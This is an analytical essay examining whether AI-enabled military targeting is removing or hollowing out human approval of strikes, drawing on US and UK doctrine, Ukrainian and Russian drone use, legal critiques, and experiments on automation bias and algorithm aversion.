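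Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, makes the fullest case for this view in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas article adapted from his June 2026 talk. In 2014 he chaired a commission on drones, which concluded that nobody could program a lethal autonomous weapon to fight on land in keeping with the Geneva Conventions. He now thinks that events are forcing people out of moment-to-moment decisions, "not because anyone has chosen this". He calls the prospect shocking but thinks armed forces should prepare for it.

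### Four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Machines shorten the time in which someone has to decide.
2. A side that waits for a person loses to a side that does not.
3. Radio links fail, and an operator who has lost contact with a weapon cannot approve anything.
4. One person cannot approve the actions of hundreds of weapons.

An army needs only one of these to be true of a mission to have a reason for dropping approval there.

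The claims about time rest on an old military theory, the "OODA loop", in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A text that the Australian Department of Defence (2024) released under freedom-of-information rules gives the usual reasoning that a side with a faster loop can outmanoeuvre its enemy, so it should avoid slowing decisions through excessive deliberation. The same text then raises the question of where this leaves any space for ethical deliberation.

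Software also makes approval seem slower by speeding up the other steps, even when the approver works at the same pace. Suppose an attack takes 60 minutes from detection to impact, including 5 for approval. Approval is then about 8 per cent of the total, so removing it would save little. If software and faster weapons cut the other 55 minutes to 5, approval takes up half of the time, and an officer trying to speed up the attack further will look there first.

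Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to pick their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the operator. An operator who needs ten seconds to judge each target would take more than half an hour to approve targets for 200 drones one at a time. Omand expects the drones in a swarm to share what they detect and decide among themselves which should attack which part of a warship or an airfield.

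### The American doctrine of April 2026

The first two premises appear in the revised US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected shift from today's "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to systems in which AI initiates them. The doctrine bases its case for completely autonomous systems on both the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI.

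The wording is imprecise. A person who launches a weapon that then hunts for its own targets has also initiated an action, so the description of present practice covers more than human approval before engagement. An action that AI initiates could be a strike or just turning a drone's camera towards a road, and the passages that Bloomberg quotes do not specify which.

The revision also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. It tells the force not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. The revision adds material on reducing civilian harm.

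Outsiders cannot check how these parts fit together because the Pentagon has not released the text, although it is unclassified. The latest public edition dates from 2018. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the new chapter, which is mostly about the future, because the official was describing the present. Someone still has to decide which decisions count as "critical".

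The doctrine is good evidence that American planners expect approval to give way in some missions. It is weaker evidence that combat will be the cause. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of a process lasting several years, which drew on exercises, wargames and a forecast of future conditions, and Bloomberg could not tell whether the Iran war had influenced it. The systems that the Pentagon is buying now are also more modest than the chapter. On 25 June, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, it announced tools to "compress the time" between intelligence and a commander's options, and said that these would not select or strike targets by themselves. (Hegseth's proposal for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a few months later, points the other way.)

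### Britain debates a requirement that was never strict

Al Carns, the British armed forces minister, said after a drone industry summit in Riga in late May 2026 that adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop. He wanted Britain to keep a human there but to be able to take the human out "when required". He insisted that this was consistent with existing policy, and said that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Some officials want human involvement to become optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*.

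The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Reader.gr's *Ανησυχία για τα AI drones*, drawing on the Guardian's coverage, reports that under the policy this can mean exercising control by setting a system's operating parameters. Class approval might therefore satisfy the policy.

Britain's promise to the United Nations has the same gap. In 2024 the UK government said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. But it defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. A weapon that seeks out targets within limits set by an accountable officer could fall outside that definition. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no British commitment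 explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, though she thought removing them could put heavy pressure on the law that protects civilians.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister over the summer, has kept up the investment. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, reports £5 billion for military drones in the Defence Investment Plan, more than £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for a new Digital Targeting Web. In August Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more openness alongside these plans.

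Some of the money is for software that leaves the decision to a person. In January 2026 the ministry awarded 26 companies four-year contracts under Asgard, a programme meant to give soldiers "rapid targeting and decision support", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. This spending is consistent with either forecast, because software that proposes attacks faster could keep a person in charge of each one or make that person the slowest part of the process.

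In February the government also began a review of its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems, which it said had to suit "the current era of threat", but it has kept its formula on human involvement. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament late in 2026 that people must stay responsible for decisions on force and that Britain would keep context-appropriate human involvement. The government has so far announced no change in response to Carns's remarks. The formula is broad enough that some British weapons could stop requiring approval for individual targets without any announced change.

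### What adversaries do, and what people say they do

Carns and the American drafters both argue from what they expect adversaries to do. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 does the same. It says that Britain's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards", a line that one member of Parliament quoted to ministers in an exchange that Westminster Brief records. Another member complained that the review does not set out how Britain will keep to such standards itself, according to UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations.

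Omand goes further, writing that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that take lethal decisions with no human involved. He names no weapon and cites no source. Neither he nor Carns, as quoted in the Financial Times, points to any Russian or Chinese doctrine instructing commanders to stop approving attacks.

Public statements by Chinese and Russian officials and experts are more ambiguous. At the UN talks in 2018, China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described these so narrowly (among other things, as impossible to stop once started) that a weapon with an off switch could escape the ban. In Russia, Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy told RTVI's *«Нашелся крайний»* that the main principle is that a person should decide, but that technology is pushing people out of the decision. He also suspects that AI will keep the laws of war better than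 people have. These are a researcher's opinions and don't show what a Russian commander's orders require. Bloomberg's account of the American doctrine would give a Russian planner better documentary grounds for expecting Washington to drop human approval than Omand offers about Moscow or Beijing.

The war in Ukraine provides firmer evidence about Russia. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia outside their operators' control. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that engineers had trained the software to find fuel canisters, and that there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three people running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett thinks treating every fuel canister as a target probably amounts to a war crime. So Russia has carried out at least one attack in a city without anyone approving the individual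 target.

But Ukraine had done something similar about two years earlier, when ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The Financial Times adds that Ukraine uses the Saker Scout, a drone that looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment.

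These cases weaken the idea that only unscrupulous adversaries drop approval, since Ukraine, which Britain has just made a partner in military AI, has also tried attacking without it. They support the broader forecast, because both armies in a long and desperate war have tried such attacks. They don't show how common the attacks are. The Financial Times reports that Russia is thought to use Lancet drones to strike autonomously, but that the extent of human involvement is unclear. There is no such evidence for China, which is not fighting a comparable war.

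### When minutes matter

The prediction came true long ago in missile defence. A missile that a ship's radar first detects 24 kilometres away arrives in 80 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and in 14 seconds if it flies at 1,700. Automatic air-defence systems, such as the Royal Navy's Phalanx gun, react faster than a human operator and have been in service for more than 20 years. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use them. Watts told a House of Lords committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that British forces had run such defences within set control parameters for decades.

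Those decades are some evidence against the forecast. The same armed forces kept requiring human approval for attacks on land, so success in one mission was not enough to spread automation to the others. Omand could answer that until recently software was too poor at recognising objects on land for anyone to try automating those attacks, which would make the past a bad guide.

A planned strike on a building is at the other extreme. The building can't move, so another hour of checking usually makes little difference to the attacker, unless the people or equipment inside are about to leave. Many attacks fall between these extremes. For the truck beside the block of flats, the small missile needed twenty-five minutes to arrive. If the commander had spent three minutes on her decision, approval would have accounted for about a tenth of the delay.

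The earlier calculation that approval takes up half of the attack needs the same correction. Removing approval saves five minutes whether the whole attack takes an hour or ten minutes. That saving matters if the target could escape or the enemy could fire in that time. If the only problem is that proposals are piling up, the force can add approvers. At five minutes each, 60 proposals an hour would keep five people busy, which is not many for a headquarters that needs far fewer targeting staff than it used to.

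### How the sceptics of approval reply

Carns asked for the ability to remove the human when required, which suggests one reason to build weapons that can fire without approval. A country cannot easily add that ability in the middle of a war, and an unprepared fleet could be lost in an afternoon, so a fair chance that an adversary will drop approval is enough to justify preparing. This is a decent argument for building the weapons, but it does not show that commanders would routinely use them in towns. Omand himself distinguishes a mine in a declared minefield from a weapon in a crowded city.

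Omand goes further and argues that approval under fire is not worth much, because a person with three seconds to decide leaves almost no record of her reasons. He proposes that commanders set weights in advance for factors such as military effect, civilian harm and confidence in the intelligence. The machine would apply the weights and log the result, and the commander who set them would answer for mistakes. He expects this to reduce errors. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, calls the idea absurd and dangerous, arguing that AI only processes data and cannot judge.

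Whether or not a machine could ever judge, Omand's weights set only how much a civilian death matters. The machine must still estimate how many people are at home behind the wall, and if that estimate is wrong, the calculation gives a wrong answer even when it is perfectly logged. Omand reports no test of such a system. He also compares the machine with a soldier who has three seconds to decide, which favors the machine because most planned strikes allow far longer.

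The sceptics could make a better reply from the strike on the school in Minab. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's investigation, in which officials said that matching sites to the files on them took days, when it had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. The United States and its ally chose when to start the war, and the targets on file included buildings and airfields, which don't move, so incoming missiles did not force that pace. If commanders will rush the checks this much when the enemy isn't forcing them to, it is hard to believe they will protect the checks when it is. But the Americans kept approval and gave the people responsible much less time for each target.

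## The view that approval is often nominal and needs binding content

Some human rights groups and international lawyers see the hurried checks in the Iran war as part of a wider problem. They expect people to go on approving most attacks, but argue that approval gives a person control only if they have the time, information and authority to refuse. Otherwise, an armed force can obey a rule requiring human approval while its software in effect chooses the targets. They therefore want binding rules on what an approval must involve.

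They usually call what is missing "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners brought into the UN talks on autonomous weapons more than ten years ago. Governments still disagree about what it requires. Rosa Villar, a researcher at the University of Aberdeen, thinks the debate has focused too much on control and too little on judgement. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar uses "control" to include being able to intervene in time, and "judgement" to mean working out whether the attack is lawful. An operator with a reliable abort button has control of a missile, but he can't judge the attack if he can't tell whether the man on his screen is a fighter.

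Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics think than of how approval works inside a military command.

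### Time to reach a different answer

A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, spreads the thousand strikes of the Iran war's first day over 24 hours and gets about 86 seconds for each targeting decision, but that figure is the average gap between strikes. Twenty approvers working at the same time could have spent almost half an hour on each, and some of the checking may have happened before the war. The American armed forces have not published how long reviewers actually took. Just Security, a legal journal, asks only how much scrutiny was realistic at that pace, which is easier to defend.

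Adding approvers also stops working when targets come too fast. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, and Jessica Dorsey cite reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At ten minutes per target, 167 people would have to be reviewing targets at all times. A headquarters that has cut its targeting staff to about 20 could not keep up with that rate.

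Much of the legal argument concerns who caused the time pressure. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, which depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot use lack of time as an excuse if it chose a method that left little time for checks. Otherwise the duty to verify would shrink whenever a force bought faster software. Human Rights Watch cites an article by Dorsey and another lawyer, Marta Bo, rather than a court ruling, so a military lawyer could contest this reading. The reading would matter most for planned strikes on buildings, where the attacker usually sets the pace.

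Woodcock and Dorsey fear that the legal standard may weaken. That standard is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. If most commanders start approving attacks within a minute, a minute may come to seem reasonable, and deaths that a slower check would have prevented may be treated as honest mistakes. This is a forecast about how lawyers and courts will behave, and it is too early to test it.

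### Information that could support a refusal

A person can accept a proposal with very little information but needs a reason to reject one. In the example of the truck beside the flats, the analyst could open a second drone's video and see the ends of the tubes. If her screen had shown only the label "rocket launcher" and a confidence score, she would have had nothing to check the label against.

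Human Rights Watch lists several things that can leave an approver in this position. The model's output may come without readable reasons. She may not know what data went into it, or the details may be classified or a company's trade secret. She may lack the training to question the system, or a procedure for doing so. She would then be applying the law to an account of the situation that she cannot test.

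Villar's objection is narrower and concerns software that generates target profiles. She does not object to a program that only displays sensor data, since an officer can still work out for himself who or what may be attacked. But when the program selects which features are relevant and presents the result as a target, she thinks he loses the context that gave the data its meaning. Her example is a civilian who takes part in the fighting. He loses his legal protection only while he is doing so, and a profile built from his past phone calls cannot establish whether he is fighting now.

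That is a strong objection to approving attacks on people from profiles alone. It is weaker against a system like Maven, which lets staff open the sensor feeds behind the objects it marks. Villar argues from concepts and does not examine what any particular system shows its users. Whether an approver has enough information to disagree will depend on the system and on how much time she has to check what it shows.

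### Options the software has already narrowed

Even an approver who examines a proposal carefully may be choosing from a list that software drew up. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, call such systems a "choice architecture", meaning that the way they filter and present information shapes what people decide. People stay in the process, but they increasingly ratify outputs and less often question the underlying intelligence. The War on the Rocks contributor calls one version of this the "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees.

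The truck example again shows how this could happen. Maven ranked the jet first because it would arrive soonest. The best option for the families was to wait until the truck drove off, but Maven listed only weapons, so the commander had to think of waiting herself. A more tired officer might have picked the better of the two listed weapons, and that would have been recorded as a considered human choice.

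Human staffs also narrow options. The 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell must have dropped many possible targets before a general saw any. But a general can ask a staff officer why a target is on the list, and the officer will sometimes admit to having been unsure. Woodcock and Dorsey value this kind of friction because it gives people room to doubt, verify and assess legality, though a force in a hurry may regard it as waste.

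### The person who takes the blame

Supporters of human approval value it because it leaves a named officer answerable for each attack. But that officer could become a "moral crumple zone", a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and those who built it.

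In targeting, this means the officer who pressed "approve" may answer for decisions that many others made. Engineers chose the training data, another agency let a file go out of date, a senior commander set the pace, and a designer decided what would fit on the screen. Investigators can identify the officer quickly, but they will have more trouble reconstructing the other decisions because, as Woodcock and Dorsey point out, these systems spread out and obscure the routes by which information reaches a commander. They add that legal responsibility remains but becomes harder to assign.

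Elish developed the idea from civilian accidents, including the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner whose pilots did not understand what was happening after the autopilot disconnected. The idea remains mostly a prediction for AI-enabled targeting. Woodcock and Dorsey do not name any officer punished for an error that began in software. The opposite could also happen, with everyone blaming the system and nobody being held responsible for the attack. Either outcome would undermine the claim that a signature ensures accountability.

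### A label that reassures

According to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that there was a human in the loop during American strikes. He was very probably right, but his answer leaves open what that person saw, how long they had to decide and how often anyone refused approval.

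Villar thinks the label is meant to provide this sort of reassurance. The public distrusts weapons that attack without human judgement because it doubts that due care would be taken to spare civilians. Requiring a person's approval suggests that someone is taking that care. She argues that this legitimacy is illusory if the person cannot assess the target.

The polls fit the first half of this argument, since people in nine countries objected much less to lethal AI when a person took part in the decision. Her claim that the human in the loop is a "pretext" is harder to accept, because armed forces have ordinary reasons to buy software that proposes targets. It saves staff, fits existing procedures and avoids the Pentagon's senior review. People can trust the "human in the loop" label more than the practice deserves even if nobody set out to deceive them.

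### What binding content would look like

Human Rights Watch asks that military AI stay within the "cognitive capacities of users", that decisions on force be deliberative and informed, and that systems be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. An officer on duty could not check most of these requirements with a clock or a form, so someone would have to turn them into procedures.

A rule could require the operator's screen to show the source and date of each piece of evidence, and to include at least one piece that did not come from the model. A bill before Congress comes close to this. It would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports. The bill is much looser about approval. It requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so an operator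 with only a veto might satisfy it.

A rule on time could cap the number of attacks that one officer may approve in an hour. The cap would have to vary with the target's surroundings, because attacking a launcher in an empty desert needs less thought than attacking one beside a block of flats. It would also force a command to choose openly between hiring more reviewers and attacking fewer targets, a choice that now tends to go unnoticed during busy shifts.

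The power to refuse is harder to set out in rules. Any approver can formally say no, but approvers may hesitate if they must prove the software wrong or if refusals count against them. A refusal should therefore need no more justification than an acceptance, and staff should not be able to take the same proposal from officer to officer until someone agrees.

Records would let outsiders check how an attack was approved. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, the War on the Rocks contributor recalls, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. To do the same for an AI-assisted attack, they would need to know the model's version, the data it used, the options it displayed, how long the officer spent on the decision and her reasons for it. They would also need records of refusals, because without them they could not tell a careful officer from one who approved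 everything.

The idea of limiting target types comes mainly from the debate on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The same distinction could apply to software that proposes targets. A tank is a military objective whatever its crew is doing, but whether a man in a flat is a lawful target may depend on what he is doing. A cautious rule would let software propose military objects but require people to make the case for targeting a person.

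Those who want these requirements to be binding are partly objecting to Directive 3000.09. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

### A ban, a pause or a redesign

The critics differ over how much of the technology they would allow. Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for a new treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the organization joined Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots in asking governments to start negotiations, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*. Such a treaty would do little about nominal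 approval, because it concerns weapons that attack without human approval.

For software that proposes targets, Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until adequate rules are in place. It is unclear what counts as "the basis". An analyst who checks and confirms a model's label herself has used AI to find the target, but perhaps not as the basis for attacking it. The moratorium would bar any use of Maven's detections in targeting if read strictly, but might change very little if read loosely.

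Villar explicitly does not argue for a ban, and the War on the Rocks contributor wants to redesign oversight so that it works at speed. Governments would agree in advance which judgements humans must make. One is whether a lawful strike is wise, for instance when the target is a commander who is exploring a ceasefire through a secret channel. Software would help with the rest by finding precedents, flagging allies' concerns and acting as a "red team", a second system used to challenge the first one's recommendations.

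This is the most practical of the proposals if wars keep getting faster, but the red team can share the first system's errors. Suppose the first system proposes 50 wrong targets and the red team's system normally catches 80 per cent of errors. If the two systems' errors are independent, 10 wrong targets remain. If 30 of the 50 come from an outdated database that both systems use, the second system catches none of those and 16 of the other 20, so 34 remain. The officer would then see two systems in agreement and have less reason to doubt either. The non-AI source that the bill requires protects against this only if it does not rely on the same database.

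### The reply from military lawyers and officers

Officials usually answer that the law already covers this. At a Senate hearing, a defence official named Marks told Senator Mark Kelly that any system the department buys, and any commander who uses it, must comply with the law of armed conflict. Kelly replied that the law might not be clear on the question, according to the exchange published by his office. Marks was right that AI creates no exemption, but the duty to comply does not specify how long an officer should look at a screen before approving a strike.

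Military lawyers have a better argument, based on the standard of the reasonable commander. The law requires an honest and reasonable judgement on the information available at the time, not certainty, and commanders have always relied on reports they could not check in person. An officer who acts on a radio intercept, for example, usually cannot question the interpreter. If relying on other people's work made approval nominal, hardly any approval in a modern war would count as real. The critics need to show that software is worse to rely on than a tired staff, and its opacity is only part of that case.

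Officers also point out that unaided people make terrible mistakes. Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan fired at the wrong place, relying on three human sources that agreed. Woodcock and Dorsey answer that people should not be compared with machines, because in practice the two produce the result together. They are right, but this does not settle whether the software helps. A fair comparison would give the same staff the same amount of time with and without the software, and they might do better either way.

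The Pentagon believes the combination is better. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the tools "amplify human judgment" and that the Iran war was validating the approach. As evidence, he cited a fourfold rise in users, an eightfold rise in daily data use and a shorter time to coordinate targeting. Those figures show that officers use the system heavily, but officers could do so and still agree to whatever it proposes.

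The critics have the most trouble answering the objection that a moratorium could block tools that might spare civilians. Much of the evidence that people are living near a target is in text and other material that staff don't have time to read through by hand. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir program, used by the U.S. Air Force, that can search such material for signs of civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in a 2024 report that the law calls for decisions based on all the information from available sources. An officer who left such a program switched off because of a moratorium might therefore be neglecting a feasible precaution.

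The evidence for the program consists of a demonstration and its maker's account, with no count of the civilians it finds or misses. An officer could wrongly conclude from an empty result that no civilians are present. Even so, a rule against using AI as the basis for an attack need not prevent its use as a reason to hold fire. A moratorium that explicitly allowed this would be easier to defend.

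## Can a person catch the software's mistakes?

An officer with the time, the evidence and the authority to refuse may still approve a wrong target because the software proposed it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite having enough evidence to reject it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is correct. Near civilians, automation bias is usually more dangerous, because it leads to a strike on the wrong place, while aversion mostly lets a real target escape. But aversion may also kill civilians if a person overrules software that has correctly identified something as not a target.

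### Two air-defence crews

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The paper gives the claim one sentence and cites an earlier think-tank report, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), rather than the Navy's inquiry. The details matter because a crew that misread correct data on a crowded display, rather than overruling a clear label out of distrust, mainly needed a better display.

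Patriot missile crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two accidents they fired on friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid failed to tell friend from enemy, and operators who trusted it were following their units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

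Neither case shows how often people catch a machine's errors. Measuring that takes an experiment in which the researchers know the right answer.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran their survey in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey in return for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. They compared these cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had some university education, drawn from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

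Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised five times, with feedback and no time limit. They then did ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each answer. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst". The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training, but the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

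The researchers counted mistakes only in the easier rounds. In the harder ones the picture hid one of the three features completely, so nobody could have checked the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
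| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer after any advice, according to the paper's summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after any advice, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |

In an experiment, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The advice was a line of text reporting the algorithm's conclusion, not a chatbot's reply, although Defense One (2026) described the error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot".

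The paper reports that the public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials, but that is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The model estimates are more useful because they cover only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, though they are less precise. They are 8.3 per cent for cadets, with a range of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, and 18.2 per cent for the public, with a range of 15.0 to 21.3 per cent.

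The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem, because they seem to include rounds in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Since chance decided whether the advice was right, it should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. The paper counts 229 cases of algorithm aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected almost nine-tenths of the right advice they received. It is much more likely that most of them had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The sample sizes support this reading, since 702 people with five easier rounds each, 45 per cent of them with AI advice, makes about 1,580 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the table. Kahn and colleagues also concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusion that people rejected right advice much more often than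 they accepted wrong advice is therefore weak.

The paper's tables and text give different rates for changing answers, and the paper does not explain why. The exact rates therefore seem unreliable, but the cadets' rate is well below the public's in both versions, so the ranking is probably right.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and, though excited by it, were less likely to think it more accurate than people. They were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. But the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores. In the same analysis, participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong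 advice, which casts some doubt on the idea that lessons about AI made the difference.

The two groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The researchers reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but people's willingness to accept a machine's advice may well have changed.

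The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see the effect of the description as a sign of sensible trust, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. A commander who tells her staff that a system has passed its tests can expect them to challenge it less, even if the tests were poor.

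The participants were students with little at stake, judging drawings of aircraft that showed no civilians. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the software's label first and then decides whether to agree. The students could compare the advice with their own answer, so the experiment may understate how often a label would mislead an analyst.

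In two virtual-reality experiments, reported in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) and *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), participants see the software's verdict before they respond. They look down from a simulated drone, and a marker turns red if the AI classifies an object as a target and blue if it does not. They must press a button while the marker is still on the screen. In one condition, the advice appears instantly but is right only 78 per cent of the time. Both projects mainly study how brain signals could make such human-AI teams more reliable, and sorting objects quickly is very different from the work of a staff officer with a map and several sources.

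### A little knowledge

In the survey that supplied the public sample, which covered about 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

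If the curve holds for officers, a half-day briefing on AI could leave them more trusting than no briefing would. But the curve measures changed answers, and people should change their answers when the advice is right. There is also little data at the top end of the scale, since only 25 people got both knowledge questions completely right.

Skill at the task had a clearer effect. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, while those who got every round right did so about 18 per cent of the time. Training may therefore need to cover how to recognise launchers and crane trucks without the software, as well as how the software works.

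### Soldiers on a copy of a real system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the two most realistic experiments. They tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of an AI system that proposes targets. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear, especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

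The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) published what appears to be the researchers' own account of the same work. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but warn that this is a single study with clear limitations.

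This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a screen proposes. It also suggests that they become more careful when civilians are at risk, as supporters of human approval would hope. But reviewers who approve fewer proposals are not necessarily rejecting the wrong ones, and the published summaries report how willing people were to approve a strike, not what share of the wrong proposals they caught. So it isn't clear that closing the gap was an improvement. The extra detail may have helped participants recognise good proposals, or it may only have made every proposal look more solid, in which case civilians would have been safer without it.

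Studies of doctors measure this more directly, because researchers can know which scans show cancer. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which researchers had an AI assistant give radiologists some wrong assessments of breast scans. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy fell from around 80 per cent to about 22 per cent among inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists, and from nearly 80 per cent to 45 per cent among very experienced ones.

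*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments on AI explanations, found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker when experts did their usual kind of work, and several of the strongest results came from online workers who had no reason to care about the task. The radiologist result does not fit this pattern well, because the radiologists were experts doing something close to their usual job and the AI still misled them. Experience may not protect people from every kind of error either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* mentions a study of pilots in which the experienced ones were more prone to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

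A targeting reviewer makes that kind of error when she overlooks a family on a roof because the software drew no box around them. The West Point experiment could not measure it, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A count of wrongly approved proposals would not include it either if the right option never appeared on the screen. The War on the Rocks contributor calls this problem the triage trap.

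### Reasons and confidence scores

Many designers hope that software will mislead people less if it gives reasons for its advice. Experiments outside the armed forces only modestly support this idea.

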